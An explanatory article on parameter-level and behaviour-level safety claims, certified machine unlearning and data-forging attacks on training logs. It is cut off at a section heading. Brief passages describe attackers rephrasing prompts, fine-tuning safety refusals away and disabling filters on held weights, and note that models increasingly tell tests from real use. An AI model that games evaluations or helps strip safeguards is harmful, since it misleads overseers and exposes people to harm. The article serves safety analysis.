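# Parameter-Level and Behaviour-Level Guarantees in AI Alignment

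## Claims about weights, claims about outputs, and who can attack a model

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI models do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them from causing harm. A developer who says a model is safe usually bases this on one of two kinds of claim. A parameter-level claim is about the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, or about the distribution of weights a training procedure produces. A behaviour-level claim is about the model's outputs on some set or distribution of inputs.

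Ordinary businesses can make both kinds of claim. A photo-sharing company makes a parameter-level claim when it tells a departing customer that its face-recognition model now has the weights it would have had without her pictures. A bank makes a behaviour-level claim when it reports that its chatbot refused 99% of requests for another customer's balance. Neither company has said that the face recogniser can no longer pick the customer out of a crowd or that the chatbot has no account data left to reveal, and it takes some work to determine whether those conclusions follow.

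### From weights to outputs

A neural network passes numbers through layers of small processing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results together with a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed, simple function to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "weight" for the strength of a connection between two neurons. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) also counts biases as weights, and this wider definition is more convenient.

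A language model takes in text as numbers that represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one token by some rule, appends it to the text and runs the network again, without changing the weights. Given the architecture (the plan of layers and connections), the weights determine these probabilities for every possible input. In symbols, a list of weights θ determines a function f_θ, and f_θ(x) is the output on the input x.

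A toy model with three weights, a, b and c, illustrates the main points. Its output on x is a × b × x + c. With the weights (2, 3, 1), the function is 6x + 1, so the input 2 gives 13.

Training finds weights by repeatedly running the model on an example, measuring the error and moving each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. The standard method is gradient descent. Suppose the toy model should return 10 on the input 2. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.01, moves the weights to (1.64, 2.76, 0.94) and the output to 9.99. The same step moves the output on the input 10 from 61 to about 46, although nobody trained the model on that input.

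Large models go through this procedure in stages. Pre-training runs it over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to new data, but it starts from weights that already work and usually needs far less data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer training a general model further on radiological images. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone else who can fine-tune the model can try to train the refusals away. As in the toy model, whoever does the training chooses the outputs on the training examples but not how the outputs on other inputs change.

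### The weights, the function and the test

The weights, the whole function, and the outputs observed on a finite test are easy to confuse, but the toy model shows how they differ. Swapping its first two weights, from (2, 3, 1) to (3, 2, 1), leaves every output unchanged because both sets give 6x + 1, so different weights can produce the same function. The weights (1, 4, 5) give a different function, 4x + 5, which also returns 13 on the input 2. A test consisting only of that input cannot distinguish 4x + 5 from 6x + 1, though they return 45 and 61 on the input 10.

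Nobody can run a language model on all its inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts of just twenty tokens, and a large safety test might contain a few thousand prompts. Anything a tester says about the rest is an inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls one result of this the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report also describes a complication absent from the toy model. It has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so the tested prompts may be unrepresentative because they look like tests.

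A claim about outputs also depends on what produced them. A model is a set of weights with an architecture, and a system is a product built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some systems include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs without changing the model's weights. If the bank measured its 99% on the finished chatbot, the figure covers the model and any filter together, and the filter may account for most of it.

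### Relative or absolute, proved or measured

A relative claim compares a model with another model. The photo company's claim is relative because it compares the company's model with the one it would get by retraining from scratch without the customer's pictures. An absolute claim, such as the bank's 99%, sets a standard that mentions no other model. Claims about weights and claims about outputs can each be relative or absolute. If the bank had said that its chatbot gives away balances no more often than last year's version, its claim would have been relative but still about outputs. "No weight is larger than 1" is an absolute claim about weights, though few people would care about such a claim except as a step towards a conclusion about outputs.

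Confusion over this is common in research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove the influence of certain data, or to remove certain knowledge. Success is measured differently for these two goals. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, the forget set. Unlearning then succeeds if the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained on the rest of the data, the retain set. They allow the comparison to use either weights or behaviour, as long as the retrained model is the baseline. Much of the work called unlearning has no such baseline. For example, on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a lower score counts as success.

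Whether unlearning has succeeded can depend on the standard used. A retrained model may still answer some questions about the forget set partly right, because the retain set or common sense supplies the answer. A model that refuses all such questions differs visibly from the retrained one, so it has gone too far by the relative standard, but it scores perfectly by an absolute standard. Yoon and colleagues also describe how the standard can change from one study to the next. The benchmark TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and checked only whether the old answers had gone. Yoon and colleagues recommend asking which guarantee an unlearning result claims and against which baseline, and the same questions are useful for safety claims generally.

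Claims also differ in whether they are proved or measured. A proof covers every case that meets its stated assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. Those assumptions may not hold in practice, so a theorem about a simple model trained in an idealised way may not apply to a commercial one. Measuring a claim on a sample of inputs requires no theory of how the model works, but the result carries over to new inputs only as far as they resemble the sample, and an attacker can look for inputs that do not.

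The contrast between proof and measurement almost disappears for a single file of weights, because anyone with the file can count exactly how many weights an edit changed. It returns when the claim concerns a distribution of weights. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so a procedure yields a different model on each run, and nobody can afford to train a large model often enough to see the whole distribution. Claims about the distribution therefore rely on proof, as in certified unlearning, whereas claims about refusal rates rest almost entirely on measurement.

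### Who attacks, and with what access

A claim's usefulness also depends on what an adversary can do to the model. Three adversary positions matter, and they can be ranked by power. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which outside software sends requests to a model running on the provider's machines.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What the developer or provider keeps |
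|---|---|---|
| API attacker | Send inputs and read outputs | The weights, the filters, the usage logs, and the power to close an account or withdraw the model |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The same, and also choose data on which the provider trains a private version of the model | All of the above, and the chance to screen the training data |
| Weight holder | Inspect, copy, edit and fine-tune the weights, and run them on any suitable machine | No technical control |

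An attacker with only API access can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and can automate the search for prompts that work. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so an attacker who can only query one model may use its answers to improve another whose weights they already have. Still, an API attacker can only use the first model in the form the developer has deployed it.

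A customer of a fine-tuning service has more access than someone who can only query a model, but less than someone who holds its weights. Discussions that divide models into "open" and "closed" tend to leave this position out. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer then queries the altered model without ever seeing its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on open releases don't remove the danger of fine-tuning stripping out safeguards, because that danger extends to any model with fine-tuning access. The premise is right, but the conclusion is somewhat hasty, because a provider can reject a suspicious dataset, monitor what the customer does with the model and close the account. It is less clear how well screening works. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,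 list the detection of disguised harmful training data among the unsolved problems of these services.

The number of people in this middle position depends on what companies choose to sell. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of OpenAI's closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers in February 2026, as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. OpenAI is winding down its own service. According to a notice that a customer relayed on the company's forum, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027, though models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Amazon's cloud division has instead expanded its service to let customers fine-tune open-weight models such as GPT-OSS and Qwen, as AWS (2026) announced in *Amazon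 Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*. The middle position hardly matters to security for these models, because an attacker can download the public weights and skip the provider's checks.

Someone who holds a model's weights has every option that other attackers have and many more. Casper and colleagues call filters trivial for a weight holder to disable, because filters sit outside the model and the holder can run it without them. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that filters are useful in a deployed product but cannot stop anyone from adapting the weights. Besides fine-tuning the model, a holder can prune it (delete some of its weights), quantize it (store them at lower precision) or merge it with another model. All of this happens on the holder's own machines, where no developer keeps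 logs. The usual measure of a safeguard against weight holders is its tamper resistance, meaning how much fine-tuning or editing they need to undo it.

### How an API attacker becomes a weight holder

These positions describe access, which can change suddenly. The simplest way is an open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for download and cannot take them back. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published the weights, and Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month.

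A leak has the same effect without the developer's consent. It is possible because the weights are a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a laboratory's know-how, by contrast, is spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and nobody can isolate it as one digital object. RAND's 2024 study named only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. But frontier models take up terabytes, which RAND counts as a help to defenders because a transfer that large is easier to notice.

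RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports that both companies are at or just below level three of five on RAND's security scale. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that level three is enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. A safety claim that holds only against API attackers therefore also depends on the developer's computer security, and it no longer holds against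 anyone who obtains a copy of the weights.

### Two questions to put to a claim

Two models with the same architecture and identical weights compute the same function, so they give the same results on every test, provided the software picks tokens in the same way. The toy model showed that models can also give the same results on a set of tests while computing different functions, or compute the same function with different weights. But developers rarely claim exact equality. They say that the weights are close to some other weights, that an edit changed few of them, or that the outputs were acceptable on most of a sample. It is far from obvious how much these approximate claims about weights imply about outputs, or the reverse.

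Whether a claim holds also depends on the attacker. A refusal rate that relies on a filter describes what an attacker using the API will meet, but it is no use against someone who runs the model without the filter. Parameter-level claims don't automatically hold against people who have the weights either, because they describe the weights as the developer left them, and a weight holder can change those within hours. Protection against weight holders therefore depends on how much work it takes to turn the developer's weights into harmful ones.

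## Certified removal of training data

Retraining from scratch would keep the photo-sharing company's promise to its departing customer exactly, but retraining a large model every time a customer leaves would take a great deal of computation. Certified removal changes the weights with less computation and comes with a proof that the result is nearly indistinguishable from retraining. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) developed the method for linear classifiers, which are simple enough that a reader can follow the whole proof. The proof is worth understanding because behaviour-level claims can be derived from this parameter-level claim by a short argument, and they hold even against someone who has the weights.

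### The definition

Since training involves chance, a comparison with retraining has to compare two distributions. The first is the distribution of weights that comes out when the company trains on its full dataset and then runs the removal procedure on one example. The second comes out when the company trains on the dataset without that example. Guo and colleagues call the removal (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible weights,

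P(unlearned weights lie in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained weights lie in T) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Both must hold for every dataset and every example in it, so the company cannot restrict the promise to easy cases.

At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.72. The δ term allows for rare events that break the limit on the ratio, and is normally tiny. If a fair coin decides whether an expert receives an unlearned model or a retrained one, the expert can tell which it is half the time by blind guessing. Leaving δ aside, no test can succeed more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1. Experiments in this field often use ε = 1, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "certified" suggests.

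The definition of certified removal borrows from differential privacy, a property of training procedures under which adding or leaving out any single example barely changes the distribution of weights. A differentially private model needs no removal procedure because no single example has much influence on it, but most such models lose considerable accuracy. Certified removal is a weaker requirement. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and copies the label of the closest one, is not differentially private, but deleting a stored example removes it perfectly.

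### One step towards the retrained weights

The main case is logistic regression, a classifier with one weight for each feature of the input. It multiplies the features by the weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

where ℓ is the loss on one example with features xᵢ and label yᵢ, n is the number of examples, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights (the "regularisation"). This loss has the shape of a bowl, so it has exactly one lowest point, w*.

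Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. At w* the gradients of all n examples and the penalty used to cancel out. Without the last example they no longer do, and the gradient of the remaining loss is −Δ, where Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*·xₙ, yₙ) is the deleted example's share. A Newton step then uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction, to jump to where the new lowest point would be if the curvature stayed the same all the way:

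w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

In least-squares regression the curvature is constant, so the update gives exactly the retrained weights and ε is 0. In logistic regression the curvature changes slightly along the way, so the update is slightly off. Guo and colleagues measure this error by the gradient at the updated weights w⁻, since the gradient would be zero at the retrained weights.

The bound on this leftover gradient holds if no feature vector is longer than 1, no example's gradient is longer than C, and the second derivative of ℓ changes at a rate of at most γ.

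1. At w* the penalty balances the average gradient of the examples, so w* has length at most C/λ, and Δ has length at most 2C.
2. The penalty gives the remaining loss a curvature of at least λ(n−1) in every direction, so the Newton step has length at most 2C/(λ(n−1)).
3. Over a step of length s, each of the n−1 remaining examples changes the curvature by at most γs. The leftover gradient is the change in curvature multiplied by the step, so its length is at most γ(n−1)s².

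Putting the second result into the third gives 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)).

For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4 satisfy the assumptions. With λ = 0.01 and n = 100,001, the Newton step has length at most 2/(0.01 × 100,000) = 0.002, and the leftover gradient is at most 0.25 × 100,000 × 0.002² = 0.1. Since the curvature is at least 1,000, w⁻ is within 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 of the weights that retraining would have given.

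### Close weights can still give the example away

A small distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, such as 0.0001, does not guarantee that the removed example has left no trace. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear regression on d features and d training examples, where example i has feature i equal to 1, all other features equal to 0, and the target value i. If training starts from zero or penalises large weights, weight i ends up nonzero when example i was in the data and exactly zero when it was not. If a removal procedure shrinks that weight to 0.001, the unlearned weights are only 0.001 away from the retrained ones, but anyone who inspects them can still tell that the example was in the data.

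An attacker with API access can see it too, because the model's output on an input with only feature i switched on is weight i. The event "weight i is not zero" has probability 0 after retraining and 1 after this removal, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. Weight distance can limit how far outputs differ, but it does not measure how much a model reveals about its training data. In logistic regression, the risk comes from the leftover gradient, whose direction may reveal the deleted example even if its norm is tiny.

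### Noise that covers the leftover gradient

The company can hide the difference by making the weights random enough. When it first trains the model, it adds a term b·w to the loss, where b is a random vector whose entries come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the weights after removal have a leftover gradient u. Subtracting u·w from the loss cancels that gradient, so these weights exactly minimize the altered loss. Retraining would have produced these same weights if the random draw had been b − u instead of b. Removal therefore differs from retraining only by a shift in the random draw, and the bound limits the length of that shift to 0.1. If the noise is wide compared with 0.1, nobody can reliably tell a shifted draw from an unshifted one.

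Guo and colleagues prove that noise with standard deviation σ = cε′/ε is enough for certified removal, where ε′ is the bound on the leftover gradient and c satisfies δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.0001, c is √(2 ln 15,000), or about 4.39. With ε′ = 0.1 and ε = 1, a standard deviation of about 0.44 is enough. A stricter ε of 0.1 raises this to about 4.4.

The noise does little harm here. With 784 features, as in an image of 28 × 28 pixels, b has a typical length of 0.44 × √784, or about 12. Since the curvature is at least 1,000, noise of this length moves the minimum by at most about 0.012.

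The noise also limits how many removals the company can make before retraining. Leftover gradients from successive removals add up, and once the bound on their total exceeds σε/c, the company has to retrain. In the worked example, a single removal reaches this limit in the worst case. Real examples usually leave much smaller gradients, and Guo and colleagues compute a second bound from the actual data, which was several orders of magnitude lower on handwritten digits. They also trained a scene classifier on a million photographs, using features from a network already trained on other data. Accepting a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, against 124 seconds to retrain the classifier.

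Some examples use up more of the budget than others. Among the handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had moved the weights most and were hardest to remove. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) uses this variation by adjusting the noise to the example being removed. With noisy training, however, it gives a full certificate only for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

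The proof may also not hold for the file that the company releases, because the proof assumes exact numbers and computers round. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how rounding errors build up over a long series of deletions. The service updates a stored, rounded summary of its data after each request, and the summary slowly drifts away from the data that remain. The new weights can then fit the stored summary perfectly and still be too far from the retrained weights. The paper's software checks the released file by computing a rigorous upper limit on its distance from exact retraining, including rounding error. By the argument about close weights, the company must still add noise to hide the deleted example.

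### From weights to outputs

The certificate is defined over weights, but it also limits what an attacker can learn from the unlearned model's outputs. The attacker might send prompts and study the answers, or search the model file for traces of the customer's pictures. Any such attack succeeds for some set of weights, and the definition covers every set of weights. The attack's probability of success on the unlearned model is therefore at most e^ε times its probability of success on the retrained model, plus δ. If the attack makes random choices, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and so it holds on average.

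Anything computed from the weights, with or without further randomness, has the same ε and δ guarantee as the weights themselves. This rule is called post-processing in differential privacy, and *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states it in general form for unlearning.

The rule also covers fine-tuning, because fine-tuning the weights on a dataset for 1,000 steps and then asking the model a question is a computation that starts from the weights. A weight holder who tries relearning will therefore get about as far with the unlearned model as with the retrained one. The certificate does not make relearning hard, since a weight holder who has the deleted data from another source can train either model on it and succeed.

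Suppose an attack succeeds against the retrained model with probability 0.02. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee limits its probability of success against the unlearned model to 0.02 × 1.105 + 0.00001, or about 0.0221. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, as in the logistic regression example, the limit rises to about 0.054.

Now suppose the attack succeeds against the retrained model 90% of the time, which could easily happen if the customer's friends also uploaded pictures of her and kept their accounts. The certificate then gives her no protection. It actually guarantees that the attack will usually work on the unlearned model, because the inequality also applies to failures. The attack fails on the retrained model with probability 0.1, so at ε = 0.1 it fails on the unlearned one with probability at most about 0.111 and succeeds at least 88.9% of the time. The proof does not establish whether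 a retrained model is the right standard in such cases.

The rule also applies only to what someone computes from the released weights, so it doesn't cover copies of the old model. If the company published its weights before the customer left, everyone who downloaded them still has a model trained on her pictures, and comparing the two versions may reveal more than either does alone. The rule doesn't cover clues from the removal process either. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) limits its certificates to the released models and notes that observable running times, iteration counts or aborted runs would need a separate analysis.

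Hsu and colleagues conclude that certificates do not readily extend to altered inputs. They looked for slightly altered versions of deleted images that an unlearned model still classifies correctly but a retrained model does not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found such versions for over 7% of the deleted images.

This result is consistent with the post-processing rule, which makes no exception for odd inputs, because the rule concerns distributions of models and Hsu and colleagues compare one unlearned model with one retrained model. Two models retrained with different random seeds can also disagree on some altered images, even though they come from the same distribution. A disagreement between two particular models therefore doesn't show that a certificate has failed. It matters mainly to an auditor who holds both models, since an attacker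 with only the unlearned model has nothing to compare it with.

### What a company gains by keeping something secret

A certificate as Guo and colleagues define it protects the deleted data even from an attacker who has the model's weights. Many attackers have less access, and a developer who relies on that can remove data with less computation or less damage to the model.

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) considers a company that receives a long series of requests to add or delete data. After each request, the algorithm continues gradient descent from the previous weights for a limited number of steps. It then adds Gaussian noise to the weights and publishes the result. The company can store either the clean weights or the noisy ones as the starting point for the next request, and the guarantee depends on this choice.

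If the company keeps the clean weights, only the published model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, and the secret clean weights may still hold traces of deleted data. If it keeps only the noisy weights, its entire internal state is indistinguishable from what retraining would have left, which Neel and colleagues call "perfect" unlearning. Perfect unlearning takes more computation, since each update starts from weights that still contain noise from the previous one. For bowl-shaped losses like the one in logistic regression, the number of steps per request stays constant if the company keeps the clean weights, but grows with the logarithm of the number of past requests if it doesn't. For convex losses that may have flat regions, their techniques don't seem to give useful perfect unlearning.

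Both versions allow the public to receive the full weights of the published model, so even the weaker guarantee holds against someone who has only those weights. It does not hold against someone who breaks into the company and copies the clean weights, so a company that chooses the weaker version relies on its computer security as well as the proof.

The method protects better than the Newton step against someone who sees the model both before and after a deletion. Because Neel and colleagues add fresh noise at every update, the two published models together satisfy differential privacy with parameters 2ε and 2δ. Guo and colleagues draw noise only once, during training, and then remove data without further randomness, so their procedure lacks this guarantee.

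### What an API attacker can learn

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, compare an API attacker directly with a weight holder. They measure leakage by mutual information, which is the average amount that observing one thing reveals about another. Deleted data can affect the answers to an attacker's queries only through the weights. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

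information in the answers ≤ information in the weights

where both sides refer to information about the forget set. An API attacker can therefore never learn more on average than a weight holder could.

The toy model illustrates why the gap may be large. Suppose that training ends at the weights (2, 3, 1) if a certain example is in the data and at (3, 2, 1) if it is not. Someone who holds the weights can tell which happened, but an attacker with only API access cannot, because both sets of weights compute 6x + 1. The weights of a large network can move in many directions with little or no effect on the outputs, and traces of a deleted example may remain in those directions.

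Golatkar and colleagues shift the weights towards an estimate of the retrained weights, then add Gaussian noise. They derive separate upper bounds for an attacker who holds the weights and one who has only API access. The bound for the weight holder depends on how much the shifted weights still differ from the retrained ones, relative to the noise, and involves as many dimensions as the network has weights. The bound for the API attacker depends on the remaining difference in outputs, and involves only as many dimensions as the outputs that the attacker's queries return.

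The test of these bounds used image networks trained on 500 images, 25 of which were then removed. At the same accuracy, the bound for a single query was orders of magnitude lower than the bound for the weights, so a developer who only has to worry about API attackers could add much less noise. But both bounds are upper limits, and the true leaks may differ by less. The bound for queries also relies on treating the network as approximately linear near its final weights, which makes it weaker evidence than the exact proof for logistic regression. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also argues that certificates about weights can be too conservative to reflect the actual privacy risk, and instead analyses how unlearning affects predictions.

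Golatkar and colleagues warn that a model may be unsafe even if its outputs look like those of the retrained model. Noise in the weights also makes the outputs noisy, which hides small differences between the models. On some inputs, the outputs barely change with the weights, so there is too little noise to hide even a tiny difference. An attacker can try to craft such inputs. In their experiments, queries with the deleted images already leaked more than queries with other images.

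The bound for an API attacker also grows with the number of queries. Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could learn as much as one who has the weights. No number of queries would distinguish (2, 3, 1) from (3, 2, 1), but far less might stay hidden in a real network.

### How far certificates reach in neural networks

The proof for logistic regression depends on the loss having a single minimum. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, and deleting one example might lead training to a different one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this non-convexity as a key barrier to certificates for deep networks.

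One workaround is to certify only a small part of the network. Developers often take a network that someone else trained on public data, freeze its weights and train a new final layer on their own data. If the frozen part was not trained on the private data, only the final layer needs a certificate. Guo and colleagues used this approach for their scene classifier. If the frozen part was trained on private data, they train it with differential privacy and add its ε and δ to those of the final layer. At an ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with only 22.7% for a network trained with differential privacy from end to end.

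*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. The method scales the weights down if their length exceeds a fixed limit, then fine-tunes on the retain set, capping the length of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise after each step. This makes a run that starts from the original model hard to distinguish from one that starts from a retrained model. The limit on weight length keeps the two starting points within a known distance, the capped gradients can't push the runs far apart, and the repeated noise gradually masks the difference in where they started.

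The standard of comparison is therefore looser than in the work of Guo and colleagues, who compare against the retrained model itself. Here, the retrained model first goes through the same noisy treatment. Meeting this standard still rules out any large leak about the forget set, because the comparison model never used that data. But it doesn't guarantee quality, because a procedure that turned every model into noise would also pass.

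Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the training data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps and could reduce accuracy almost to zero. They then fine-tuned on the retain set without noise, which leaves the certificate intact by the post-processing rule. On CIFAR-10, the larger network got back to 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. With a small trainable network on top of a frozen public ResNet-18, the reduction was smaller, and the method needed about 10% fewer passes than retraining to reach 85% accuracy.

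The main obstacle is the number of weights. If each of d weights receives noise of standard deviation σ, the total noise vector has a length of about σ√d, which is 141σ for 20,000 weights and about 2,090σ for 4.36 million. The useful part of each step, meanwhile, stays under its cap. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) shows the effect on ViT-Tiny, a small image network. The method of Koloskova and colleagues cut the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of fine-tuning didn't restore it.

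Dolgova and Stich divide the weight space into blocks and apply the noisy steps to one block at a time, which spreads out the damage. They also replace the fixed limit on the distance between the two starting points with an estimate. To make this estimate, they trained ten pairs of models, one model in each pair with a deletion like the one in question and the other without, measured how far apart the weights ended up, and took a cautious value from the results.

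With these changes, they worked with a network of 4.36 million weights, with ViT-Tiny, and with all of ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. When they removed one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the unlearned model reached 83.4% accuracy on test images, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. Unlearning took less than a minute, compared with 46 minutes for retraining.

Because of the estimate, a parameter-level claim that looked purely mathematical rests partly on measurement. The proof holds only if the original and retrained weights are as close as estimated, and ten pairs of runs cannot guarantee that. If the estimate later turns out to be too low, Dolgova and Stich can calculate a new, weaker ε for the same model without running the removal again.

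They also argue that some such compromise may be necessary. Suppose a removal procedure takes a fixed number of steps, far fewer than retraining, and has a certificate that holds for any starting weights. If it started from random weights, the certificate would guarantee a result about as good as if it had started from the fully trained model. The procedure would then be a way to train from scratch in far fewer steps than training needs. So a procedure of this kind cannot be both fast and accurate. A certificate that allows for both has to rely on the original and retrained models starting out close together.

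ResNet-18 is still about ten thousand times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. The certified removal work closest to language models covers only a final layer, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on frozen representations from a model with 3 billion weights. This is enough when the data to be removed was used to train only that layer. It does not help someone who wants their text removed from a language model's pre-training data, because that text shaped the frozen part of the model.

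## Problems with using a retrained model as the standard

A certificate of removal is only as useful as the retrained model it refers to, and researchers have found several problems with that standard. Nobody can tell from a model's weights which data produced them. When training runs in stages, popular unlearning methods may be unable to match the retrained model's behaviour. A retrained model may also do what the removal was meant to prevent.

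### Different data can give the same weights

Suppose the photo company keeps its model unchanged after the customer leaves, but tells her it has retrained without her pictures. As evidence, it could give an outside verifier a training log. The log records the weights at many checkpoints during training, and the small group of examples (the minibatch) used in each step. The verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that they lead to the recorded weights. Different machines round numbers differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small errors.

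Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* how a company could fake such a log, a technique they call forging. The company keeps every checkpoint but replaces each minibatch containing the customer's pictures with one that produces nearly the same step without them. This can work because a step of gradient descent depends only on the minibatch's average gradient, which many different minibatches can share.

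A model with a single weight w illustrates the trick. Its output is w × x, and its loss on an example with target y is (wx − y)², so the gradient is 2x(wx − y). At w = 1, the departing customer's example (x = 2, y = 4) and somebody else's example (x = 1, y = 5) both have a gradient of −8, so with a step size of 0.01, either one moves w to 1.08. At w = 1.08, their gradients differ (−7.36 and −7.84), so the company has to look for a new substitute at the next step.

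Large minibatches make substitutes easier to find. If the updates from single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples differs from the overall mean by r or more with probability at most σ²/(br²). With σ² = 1, a minibatch of 1,000 examples lies within 0.1 of the mean at least 90% of the time, and one of 10,000 at least 99%. Two minibatches that both lie within 0.1 of the mean are within 0.2 of each other, even if they have no examples in common. Thudi and colleagues build on this to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that an entirely separate dataset can forge. The proof assumes that the company can choose the size of its minibatches and collect as much data as it likes.

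They also tested forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A random search over minibatches of 1,000 examples reproduced individual training steps with an error of about 10⁻⁶. When the search could use only 1,000 examples in total, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

Whether a verifier would accept such errors depends on how much error honest computation produces. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured this error for several types of network in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Existing forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding error, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of rounding error would catch them. An exact forgery may exist in theory, but it must consist of valid examples, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one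 may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a randomly drawn data point is extremely unlikely to match a given gradient closely. This doesn't rule out forgery, because a forger can search for a match instead of drawing points at random. A training log is therefore decent evidence against the forgeries achieved so far, but it doesn't prove which data the company used.

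### A claim about a procedure survives forging

Thudi and colleagues conclude, much more broadly, that only the procedure can define unlearning, not the weights. They are right about a single set of weights. If training could have produced the same weights with or without the customer's pictures, inspecting the file won't reveal whether they were used.

But the (ε, δ) certificate is a claim about a training procedure, which includes the rule for drawing minibatches at random. The certificate compares two distributions of weights. A forged log describes a run with hand-picked minibatches, which honest retraining would almost never draw. Thudi and colleagues respond that a company could adopt a sampling rule that favours the forged minibatches until the two distributions match. However, that would be a different training procedure, and adopting it would not change whether a certificate for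 the original one is true.

Forging isn't always possible either. In the linear regression where each example has its own feature, only example i has a gradient in the direction of weight i. No minibatch without that example can move the weight away from zero, so the company could not find a substitute minibatch.

Forging does show that a theorem about a procedure gives little assurance to a customer who cannot check that the company ran it. Thudi and colleagues say that certified methods need this extra check, and suggest cryptographic proofs of computation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops one version with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the company prove that it ran the unlearning computation without revealing the data. It includes defences against two known ways of forging. Still, Thudi and colleagues warn that a company could give a valid proof of a computation on minibatches it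 had forged beforehand, so the verifier also needs to know where the data came from.

### What an audit can detect

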